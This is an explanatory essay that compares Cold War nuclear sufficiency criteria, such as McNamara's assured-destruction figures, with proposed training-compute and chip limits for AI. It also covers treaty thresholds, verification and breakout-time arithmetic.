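# How much AI is enough? Candidate measures for deterrence and arms control

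## What "enough" meant in nuclear strategy, and what a measure of AI would have to do

In defence planning, sufficiency is the idea that beyond some level, more weapons add little to a state's security. American officials worked this idea out for nuclear forces in the 1960s and put a number to it. Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military power, which raises the questions of whether a state could say that it has enough AI and whether rivals could agree on how much is too much. Answering the first question requires a sufficiency criterion, which is a stated level of capability beyond which a state judges that more adds little to its security. Answering either question requires a way to measure AI. The candidate measures are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the capability a model shows in tests, the size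 of one side's lead over another, and the ability to sabotage a rival's projects. Nuclear planning is a fair standard for judging these measures because a government did arrive at a number for its nuclear forces, and its officials wrote down how.

### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, set out the reasoning in a December 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He gave the nuclear forces two jobs and put assured destruction first. This was the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an attacker after absorbing its first strike. It requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. The other job was damage limitation, which meant reducing the harm from a Soviet attack by destroying Soviet weapons before launch, shooting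 down those on their way, and sheltering the population.

McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much damage would deter. He thought it reasonable to assume that the loss of 25 percent of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society, and that any industrialised country would find such a punishment intolerable. To turn this into a quantity of weapons, the memorandum gave estimates of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, would do to Soviet cities if the attacker aimed to kill as many people as possible. Three rows give the shape of the result, for a population of 240 million with little protection against fallout:

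| One-megaton warheads delivered | Deaths | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

Four hundred warheads, or 400 megatons, is the smallest attack in the full table that meets both halves of the criterion. Two hundred would kill 19 percent of the population and destroy 65 percent of industry, just short on each count. Past 400, each additional warhead does less damage because the remaining targets are smaller. By simple division, the first 400 warheads kill about 170,000 people each, the next 400 about 65,000 each, and the 800 after that about 30,000 each. Beyond roughly 850, the attacker is aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Total deaths still rise well past 400, while industrial destruction nearly levels off. Choosing 400 also required McNamara's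 judgement about what a society could bear.

The 400 also includes only warheads that arrive, so a country would need to own more. To work out how many more, planners multiply four rates: the share of the force ready to fire at once, the share of those weapons that survives the enemy's first strike, the share that then works as planned, and the share that gets through the enemy's defences. If each rate were 90 percent, for example, about 66 of every 100 warheads would arrive, and delivering 400 would take an arsenal of about 610.

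McNamara's example used Minuteman, the American missile based in underground silos. He estimated that the United States would need 540 launchers to attack 150 Soviet cities, which held a quarter of the country's population and two-thirds of its industry. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and aimed 300 of its missiles at the Minuteman force, the United States would need 950.

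### Why a number was possible

The calculation had an end because a planner working down the list of targets would run out of places worth a warhead. By the memorandum's figures, the ten largest Soviet cities held 8.3 percent of the population and 25 percent of industrial capacity, the fifty largest held 18.3 percent and 52 percent, and the two hundred largest held 30 percent and 73 percent.

Weapons came in units that one side could count, at least roughly, from outside the other's borders. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara compared 934 American intercontinental missile launchers with an estimated 310 to 364 Soviet ones for 1966. Forecasts were less reliable than counts, and in the same document he raised his estimate of the Soviet force for fiscal 1968 to between 600 and 700 launchers, where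 intelligence analysts had expected 514 to 582.

Probably the most important point is that the damage the United States could do did not depend on matching the Soviet arsenal. Soviet cities would have been just as easy to destroy if the Soviet Union had had twice as many missiles. Soviet forces affected how many weapons the United States needed only to the extent that they could destroy American weapons on the ground or intercept them in flight, which explains the difference between the 540 launchers and the 950. McNamara even saw an advantage in Soviet missiles that were harder to destroy, because Soviet leaders would then feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis, according to *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a Joint Chiefs of Staff digest of his statements.

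Damage limitation had no comparable stopping point. McNamara observed in 1964 that each side's damage limitation problem was the other side's assured destruction problem, because whatever protected Americans reduced the damage the Soviet Union could threaten to inflict. He expected the Soviet Union to answer better American defences with additional missiles that would cost less than the defences.

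### A number for the budget

The criterion also gave the Pentagon a way to limit its force requirements. William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised McNamara, recalled him repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" According to *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara and his staff answered with some arbitrary assumptions, and the result was a much smaller force requirement than the previous doctrine, counterforce, had implied. Counterforce meant targeting the enemy's weapons, so the target list grew with every new Soviet silo. The armed services, especially the Air Force, could use it to justify budget increases. *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, in the same magazine, gives this as one reason McNamara switched to assured destruction in December 1963. The other was his belief that the horror of an all-out exchange was the best protection against one.

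In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara applied the criterion to an Air Force request for 200 new bombers, which would cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion over five years. He replied that, after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorised could kill 105 million people and destroy about 78 percent of industry. The existing bombers would add 10 to 15 million deaths and a percentage point or two to the industry destroyed. He was not convinced that assured destruction could justify buying the new bomber.

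He used the criterion to argue against buying more weapons, but he did not shrink the force to fit the number. In 1966 he described the missile force as several times the size that assured destruction required, and proposed to keep it that way. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) he told the public that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

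The number was also less firm than it looked. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later gave the criterion as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, a lower industrial share than in 1964. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that they called it a judgement that the Secretary reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists other officials' figures, including 232 warheads from Admiral Arleigh Burke and "a few hundred" missiles from General Maxwell Taylor. Keith Payne, a critic of the whole method, objected in a 2012 Brookings paper that it gave a very hard question an answer of "apparent mathematical precision". He has a point about the precision, but the three estimates were close enough for deciding whether to buy another 200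 bombers, since they lie within a factor of two of one another and far below the arsenal of the day.

### Comparison comes back in

Richard Nixon's administration, which took office in January 1969, wanted to negotiate with Moscow over these forces in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The goal of superiority made this difficult, because Soviet leaders would not concede it and American sceptics of the talks would attack a president who gave it up. In Arms Control Wonk's (2013) account, the administration adopted "strategic sufficiency" to avoid both problems. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended that the National Security Council endorse four criteria for sufficiency at its meeting on 18 June, according to the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969). The criteria became policy six days later in the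 council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969).

The United States was to keep high confidence that its second-strike force could deter an all-out surprise attack, and to give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis. It was also to be able to prevent Americans from suffering "significantly more deaths and industrial damage" than the Soviet side in a nuclear war, and to deploy defences that would keep damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

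None of the four contains a figure. The third also changes the planner's question, because it concerns the ratio between two countries' losses. In the 1964 population tables, the fifty largest American cities held 97.5 million people, 46.5 percent of the country, while the fifty largest Soviet cities held 44.7 million, or 18.3 percent. An even exchange of warheads against those cities would put more than twice as many Americans as Soviet citizens at risk. This did not matter for assured destruction, since the Soviet Union would lose enough either way. Under the 1969 wording, it counts as a shortfall. The United States could close it only with more weapons, more defences or more shelters, and the next Soviet deployment could reopen it.

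Because the word "significantly" leaves some latitude, two rivals could both satisfy such a rule, but only while their expected losses stayed roughly equal. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from a later review of nuclear policy, describes the directive as the only formal presidential guidance on the subject apart from the SALT decisions, and as guidance on what forces to acquire.

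### Floor, ceiling and trigger

A measure can serve as a floor, a ceiling or a trigger, and arguments about "enough" often slide from one to another.

A floor is the least that a state needs. Assured destruction was a floor, because McNamara held that the force must be "at least large enough" to destroy the enemy societies. A state can set its floor alone, without telling anyone.

A ceiling is the most that the parties to an agreement may have. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* places New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, among the agreements that let countries build a weapon but limit how many they possess. A ceiling requires far more than a floor does, because the parties have to agree on exactly what the limit covers and be able to keep to it and check on each other. All of this gets harder as the number of parties grows. The superpower treaties had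 complicated rules, but only two governments had to accept them.

A trigger is the point at which a rival responds. In 1966 McNamara told the Senate that the United States should time a light missile defence to the pace of the Chinese threat. He did not expect China to field a significant intercontinental force before the mid-1970s, so he saw no need to decide on production yet. For AI the response might be sabotage, as in the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

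Triggers depend on warning, which can come too late. McNamara's fiscal 1968 memorandum included an option to defend the Minuteman silos if an extreme Soviet threat appeared. Funding production in fiscal 1967 and 1968 would have provided the first defended squadrons in fiscal 1972. Yet he thought that the United States might not detect a Soviet programme to put several warheads, each with its own target, on one missile until about three years before the Soviet Union deployed them in significant numbers. If the government had waited for that evidence before funding production, the defence might have arrived after the threat.

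One figure cannot serve all three purposes. Four hundred delivered warheads made sense as a floor, but a ceiling of 400 warheads owned would have been dangerous, because a country that lost half of them in a surprise attack would have fallen below its own floor. A workable ceiling has to be high enough for every party to meet its floor.

### Five tests for a measure

A measure of AI has to meet five requirements to play the role that delivered megatons played for nuclear forces. It has to track security, and a rival has to be able to check it. There has to be a level beyond which having more stops mattering, that level has to hold as technology improves, and both sides have to be able to reach it at once. Assured destruction did not cleanly meet all five, so imperfection alone is not a reason to reject a measure of AI.

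The nuclear measure was linked to security in two steps, from warheads to deaths, and from deaths to the fear a Soviet leader would feel when deciding whether to attack. Engineers could estimate the first step. The second was a guess about that leader's thinking, though a plausible one given how many people would die. A measure of AI could more easily fail to track security. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general technology with countless civilian uses, developed mostly by private companies and research organisations. A government could measure a rival's AI exactly and still learn little about what the rival could do with it in a conflict.

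Missiles could be checked partly because launchers are large and stay put. Under SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments relied on their own intelligence collection. Lamberth and Scharre think verification is especially difficult for AI, as for any military software, and suggest intrusive inspections, rules about features visible from outside, or restrictions on computing hardware. They also quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on a trade-off in every inspection regime: the openness that proves one side's compliance may expose weaknesses the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war.

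The damage table is the model for a measure that shows the point at which more stops mattering, or at least matters much less. Damage levelled off in the table because the Soviet Union had only so many cities. AI has uses across a whole economy and no obvious equivalent to that constraint, so a proponent of an AI limit would have to show at what point more AI starts to matter much less, and why.

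Improving technology also made the nuclear criterion harder to meet, because the force needed to inflict a fixed level of damage could grow, as with the jump from 540 launchers to 950. A full Soviet shelter programme would have cut the deaths from 400 warheads from 28 percent of the population to about 21 percent, below the 1964 standard. Limits that depend on a technical detail can fail completely. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released the gas from canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at the Second Battle of Ypres, so the wording of the ban did not cover it.

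Whether a measure can calm a rivalry depends on whether both sides can meet it at once. Two countries can both have a second-strike force, and each may be safer because the other has one. They cannot both have a defence that keeps the other's retaliation to a tolerable level, since success for one means failure for the other. A standard of superiority fails for the same reason, and more obviously.

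### How a frontier model is made

Applying these tests to AI requires some idea of what can be counted. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In the first stage of development, called training or pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, code and often images, and has it predict each next piece. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error, and repeats this trillions of times. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the model is in use, it runs again for every piece of text it produces, and it often does better on a hard problem if it can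 reason at length or if many copies work in parallel.

Each stage consists mostly of multiplying very large arrays of numbers, which specialised chips do far faster than ordinary processors. Training needs thousands of these chips, closely linked, to get through the data in weeks or months. Post-training needs them to generate and score the model's attempts and to adjust its parameters. Every running copy of the model also occupies chips, so the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a data centre that trains a model one month can run copies of it the next.

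## Training compute and chip counts as limits

Most proposals to limit AI start with training compute, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

### Estimating training compute

A good rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. They then perform about four more per parameter to work out how to change the parameters to reduce the error.

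DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a convenient example because its developer published the figures needed to calculate its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and only these active parameters enter the calculation. The training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Another way to estimate a model's total training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and how long they run. Treaty drafters often use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit. It can perform 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision, and about twice as many at a lower precision called FP8. At half their FP8 speed, 1,000 H100s would complete DeepSeek-V3's training in about 38 days. An inspector who knew both the model and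 the machines could compare the two estimates and ask about any large gap.

It is less clear what the total should include. For example, a developer can train a small model on text that a larger model generated, and the rule of thumb would count only the small model's training. The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) would also count the larger model's training, data preparation and any later fine-tuning, but not trial models that people examined and discarded. A treaty would have to settle such questions in advance, because a developer near the limit would benefit from leaving compute out of the total.

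### Why treaty drafters choose compute

A compute limit is a number, so the parties have less room to argue about what they agreed to. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In an early proposal of this kind for AI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning the development of systems above an agreed amount of compute.

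Another advantage of compute is that developers and regulators can calculate it before training begins, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance. A model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on compute applies whatever the danger turns out to be.

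Finally, training compute is an attractive measure because it requires physical chips, which are expensive and hard to make. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium. Unlike software, which can cross a border in seconds at almost no cost, thousands of AI chips need a building, power and cooling, and only a few companies can manufacture them.

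### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty text that specifies all its numerical limits. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto over its technical body.

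The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of that size would cost roughly a million dollars, and it is under a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The paper does not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the sense that concerns it. The limit is well below those models because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because the paper expects a year or two to pass before any such treaty takes effect. By then, better methods would produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

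Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal under supervision. Before starting one, a developer would have to give the coalition's technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without telling anyone. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

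Models that already exist need a separate rule. The paper counts between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had released the parameters of many of these for anyone to download, so no treaty could withdraw them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can turn one into a much stronger model.

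The remaining limit is on chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed or memory, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspection. The rule covers chips in one place and chips linked by a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their FP8 speed, these 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to make cheating unattractive. However, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over a week, so the owner of a small unmonitored set could do a training run that should have been supervised. The proposal acknowledges that this is feasible.

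MIRI "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but uses compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. It describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the treaty begins, is too little to produce superintelligence.

This makes the draft different from McNamara's calculation, which started from what the United States needed. Scher and his colleagues start from a danger that they think all countries share, and choose a limit that they hope is low enough to avoid it. They set a maximum but no minimum, because their calculation does not include how much AI either country needs for its own defence. A government that did not share their fear of superintelligence would therefore have no reason, based on the calculation alone, to think that 10^24 FLOP was enough.

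### Rival limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that four specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The other four deal mainly with verification methods and leave the numbers open. In the table, "regulated" means the activity needs a licence, a report or monitoring.

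| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

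The 10^25 figure is less firm than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of the initial ceilings cited in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. The limits in the other bans still differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal under the MIRI draft, while Aguirre's limit would have allowed a developer to use 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 required.

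The gap exists partly because the two limits have different purposes. The MIRI draft's limit is meant to keep new models weaker than existing ones, so it has to be below the training compute of frontier models. Aguirre set his cap above the training compute of any model at the time, as a last barrier against a runaway advance to superintelligence. For powerful systems below the cap, he relies on other measures, including strict legal liability for developers and safety standards that get tougher as systems become more capable. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and would probably not prevent AI capable of serious disruption unless it were quite low.

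Uncertainty accounts for the rest of the gap. No experiment has established how much compute a dangerous model would need, so cautious and permissive authors can each defend a different number. People proposing AI limits have no equivalent of the list of cities that Cold War planners could all work from.

### Total compute and speed

A cap on total FLOP limits how much computation goes into one model, however long it takes, while a cap on FLOP/s limits how fast a party can compute. A developer could still accumulate a large total under a FLOP/s cap by running its hardware for longer. The MIRI draft combines the two kinds of limit. Its 16-chip rule keeps unmonitored hardware so slow that an illegal training run would take years, though the rule itself bans nothing.

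Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s instead limits how fast a model in use can produce its outputs. The cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their standard speed. His lower figure of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, applies to hardware. According to Keep the Future Human, a connected group of chips above that size would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.

Neither kind of limit fully describes a machine. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that training can also depend on how fast chips move data in and out of memory and exchange it with one another, so two data centres with the same FLOP/s may not be equally good at training. They still prefer the simpler figures for limits, and would leave memory and the connections between chips to follow-up investigations.

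### Thresholds already in law

The thresholds now in law are much weaker than any of these bans. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate security. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

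Neither law stops a company from training a model of any size. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports this more modest use of compute thresholds, to filter out most models and mark the rest for closer scrutiny. The same approach could work between countries. *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces a proposed treaty under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security.

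A threshold of this kind can tolerate a good deal of error, because a company whose harmless model is caught just does some unnecessary testing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's line by the end of 2028, which would mean a lot of paperwork but no loss of security for any country. An error in a ban's threshold would either deprive a country of a useful technology or permit the danger that the ban was supposed to prevent. A number that works well in the AI Act may therefore be far too crude for a treaty between rivals.

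### Does compute track security?

The AI counterpart of estimating deaths from warheads is estimating a model's capabilities from compute, and nobody can do this reliably. Among models from the same period, those with more training compute tend to be more capable. But good data and methods can make up for less compute, and MIRI counts this among the main limitations of FLOP thresholds, along with uncertainty about how much a model gains from post-training and from reasoning at length during use.

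Companies forecast the results of large training runs using scaling laws, which relate the compute used in pre-training to the model's error in predicting text. No one can infer from a low error alone whether a model could plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon. Someone would have to establish that link separately and show that the tests behind it reflected real work. The laws also hold only while methods and data stay the same, and they keep changing because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that yield the same capability from less compute.

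A limit on training compute is also an incomplete measure of security, because it leaves out how much a country can do with a model once it has one. Suppose two rivals each train a model with 10^24 FLOP, but one has a hundred times as many chips. That country can run about a hundred times as many copies, which could search for software vulnerabilities or work on weapons research in parallel. The two countries would count as equal under the training limit, even though the one with more chips would probably have a military advantage.

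Counting chips would capture that difference, so a country's total stock of chips is probably a better guide to its military potential than the size of its largest training run. Yet none of the four proposals with thresholds sets a number for a country's whole stock. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the United States and China jointly cap the annual production of AI chips. A national cap would also be harder to justify, because banks, search engines and hospitals use the same chips, and a count would not separate a rival's civilian uses, such as medical research, from its military ones.

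Training compute does worse than delivered megatons did on the first of the five tests. A government can use it to estimate roughly how advanced a rival's models might be, but can learn little from it about what the rival could achieve with them.

### Could a rival check it?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, checking that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, and finding chips a country has hidden. Each task is harder than the one before it.

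New chips are the easiest to monitor because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies supply the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow every AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain but still think monitoring production is quite feasible.

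The draft requires an inventory of chips already in use. Each country would have 120 days to gather every set larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. These rules resemble the declarations of missiles and launchers under the nuclear treaties.

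A chip's location does not show what it has computed. Nuclear inspectors once faced a simpler version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that would expose a harmful system in advance. A compute limit does not depend on such a measurement, but it does require evidence of how much computation the chips performed and whether it was used for training.

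*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, sets out several ways to get that evidence. The operator of a data centre could declare what work its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun samples of it on a small set of trusted computers to check whether the results matched. Power meters and other sensors could be used to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared work fell well short of that estimate, the operator would have to explain the gap. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange and check it against the declaration. The chips could also keep secure records of what they ran.

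Most of this technology is unfinished. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research made substantial progress. Engineers still needed to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Nobody had a reliable way to confirm from the traffic between chips that a data centre had run only its declared work, or to detect code and data written to fool the reruns. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chip security features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

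Until then, the draft would give inspectors continuing access to the facilities and require operators to turn off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Switching chips off is reliable, but the owner also loses their civilian uses. Inspection brings back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified, since inspectors who can read a country's training code and data might learn things of military value. The draft tries to limit this risk by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices and by giving foreigners less physical access to sensitive sites, which are also the sites a rival would most want to inspect.

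Staff interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary espionage need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider these the most readily available methods, but how well the methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Hidden facilities are the hardest problem. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would account for much of the rest and leave about a million chips with no known owner.

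Large groups of such chips are much easier to find than small ones. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. The detection results come from a single small study of facilities that nobody was trying to conceal, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

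Whether a rival could check a compute limit therefore depends heavily on how high it is. At half their FP8 speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and the hundred in the container would take four months. To reach 10^27, 1,000 chips would need 32 years and 10,000 would need more than three. Missing a single small site could therefore defeat a limit of 10^24, though a limit of 10^27 could hold even if inspectors missed a good many. MIRI recognises that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, but gives this little weight because it considers setting the limit too high the greater danger. Its choice may be right for preventing superintelligence, but each government would have to trust that its rival has no undeclared site with 1,000 chips.

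## How long a compute limit would hold

A compute limit can fail after a treaty takes effect, even if everyone accepts the number and inspectors can check it. One government may break the limit, and its rivals then have only until the forbidden training run ends to respond. Or every government may obey the limit while better methods make the permitted models more and more capable.

### Breakout time

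Breakout time is how long a party that decides to break a limit would need to reach the forbidden level. For training compute, it is the forbidden number of operations divided by the speed at which the party's chips can work:

breakout time = forbidden FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, about that of an H100 at its standard precision, and gets 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same sum for other limits and other numbers of chips gives a wide range:

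| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These times leave out preparing the data, repairing broken hardware and post-training, all of which would add time. But a developer that trained at the lower FP8 precision and got half of peak speed would need only two-fifths as long.

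Cutting a country's chips by 90% makes its breakout time ten times longer, but only very deep cuts would matter. The worldwide count used by Koopmanschap and Barten lists 1.12 million chips in China that are not traced to a particular company. If each were as fast as the chip in the example, and engineers could link them all, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days. A tenth of them would need 26 days. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing models, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the short breakout time.

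For an agreement to hold, the time it takes to detect a violation, plus the time before a response takes effect, must be shorter than the time the violator needs, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's (2026) economic model of a pause in AI development. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, all of this might have to happen within 29 days, the length of one training run. The chip registers in the MIRI draft may go 90 days between updates, which is long enough for three such runs. On-site inspectors could raise the alarm much sooner, but a government that had decided to break the agreement openly could expel them.

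Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rule out a secret run on declared chips by having the operator show inspectors that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation. On the chips in the example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. An operator with 100,000 chips that could hide 1 percent of their time would need almost eight years to reach that total but only 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a low limit requires nearly perfect records.

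A late response may also be useless, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Inspectors can watch a government cut up an illegal missile, but a government that deleted an illegal model might have no way to prove to a rival that no copies remained. The parameters of the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

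### Growing computing power during a pause

The estimate of 29 days also holds only if the country's stock of chips stays the same. A ban on large training runs does not stop companies from buying chips to run existing models, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause. At that rate, the time would fall from 29 days to about 14 after six months and 7 after a year.

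In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of compliance it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap in capability had not changed. A detection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. To keep deterring violations, the parties would have to pay for more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months, or after 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. The inputs are illustrative and partly come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the dates are not predictions. The general point, that a violator could catch up faster the longer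 the pause lasts, depends only on the assumption that chips keep accumulating.

### How better methods loosen a limit

A compute limit can weaken even if everyone complies, because algorithms improve. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer that stays within a fixed limit L can do what would have taken L × g^t at the start. Researchers call this product effective compute. It reaches ten times the original limit when g^t = 10, or after 1/log10(g) years.

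| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years until a limit allows ten times the effective compute | Effective compute allowed by a 10^24 limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10^26 FLOP |
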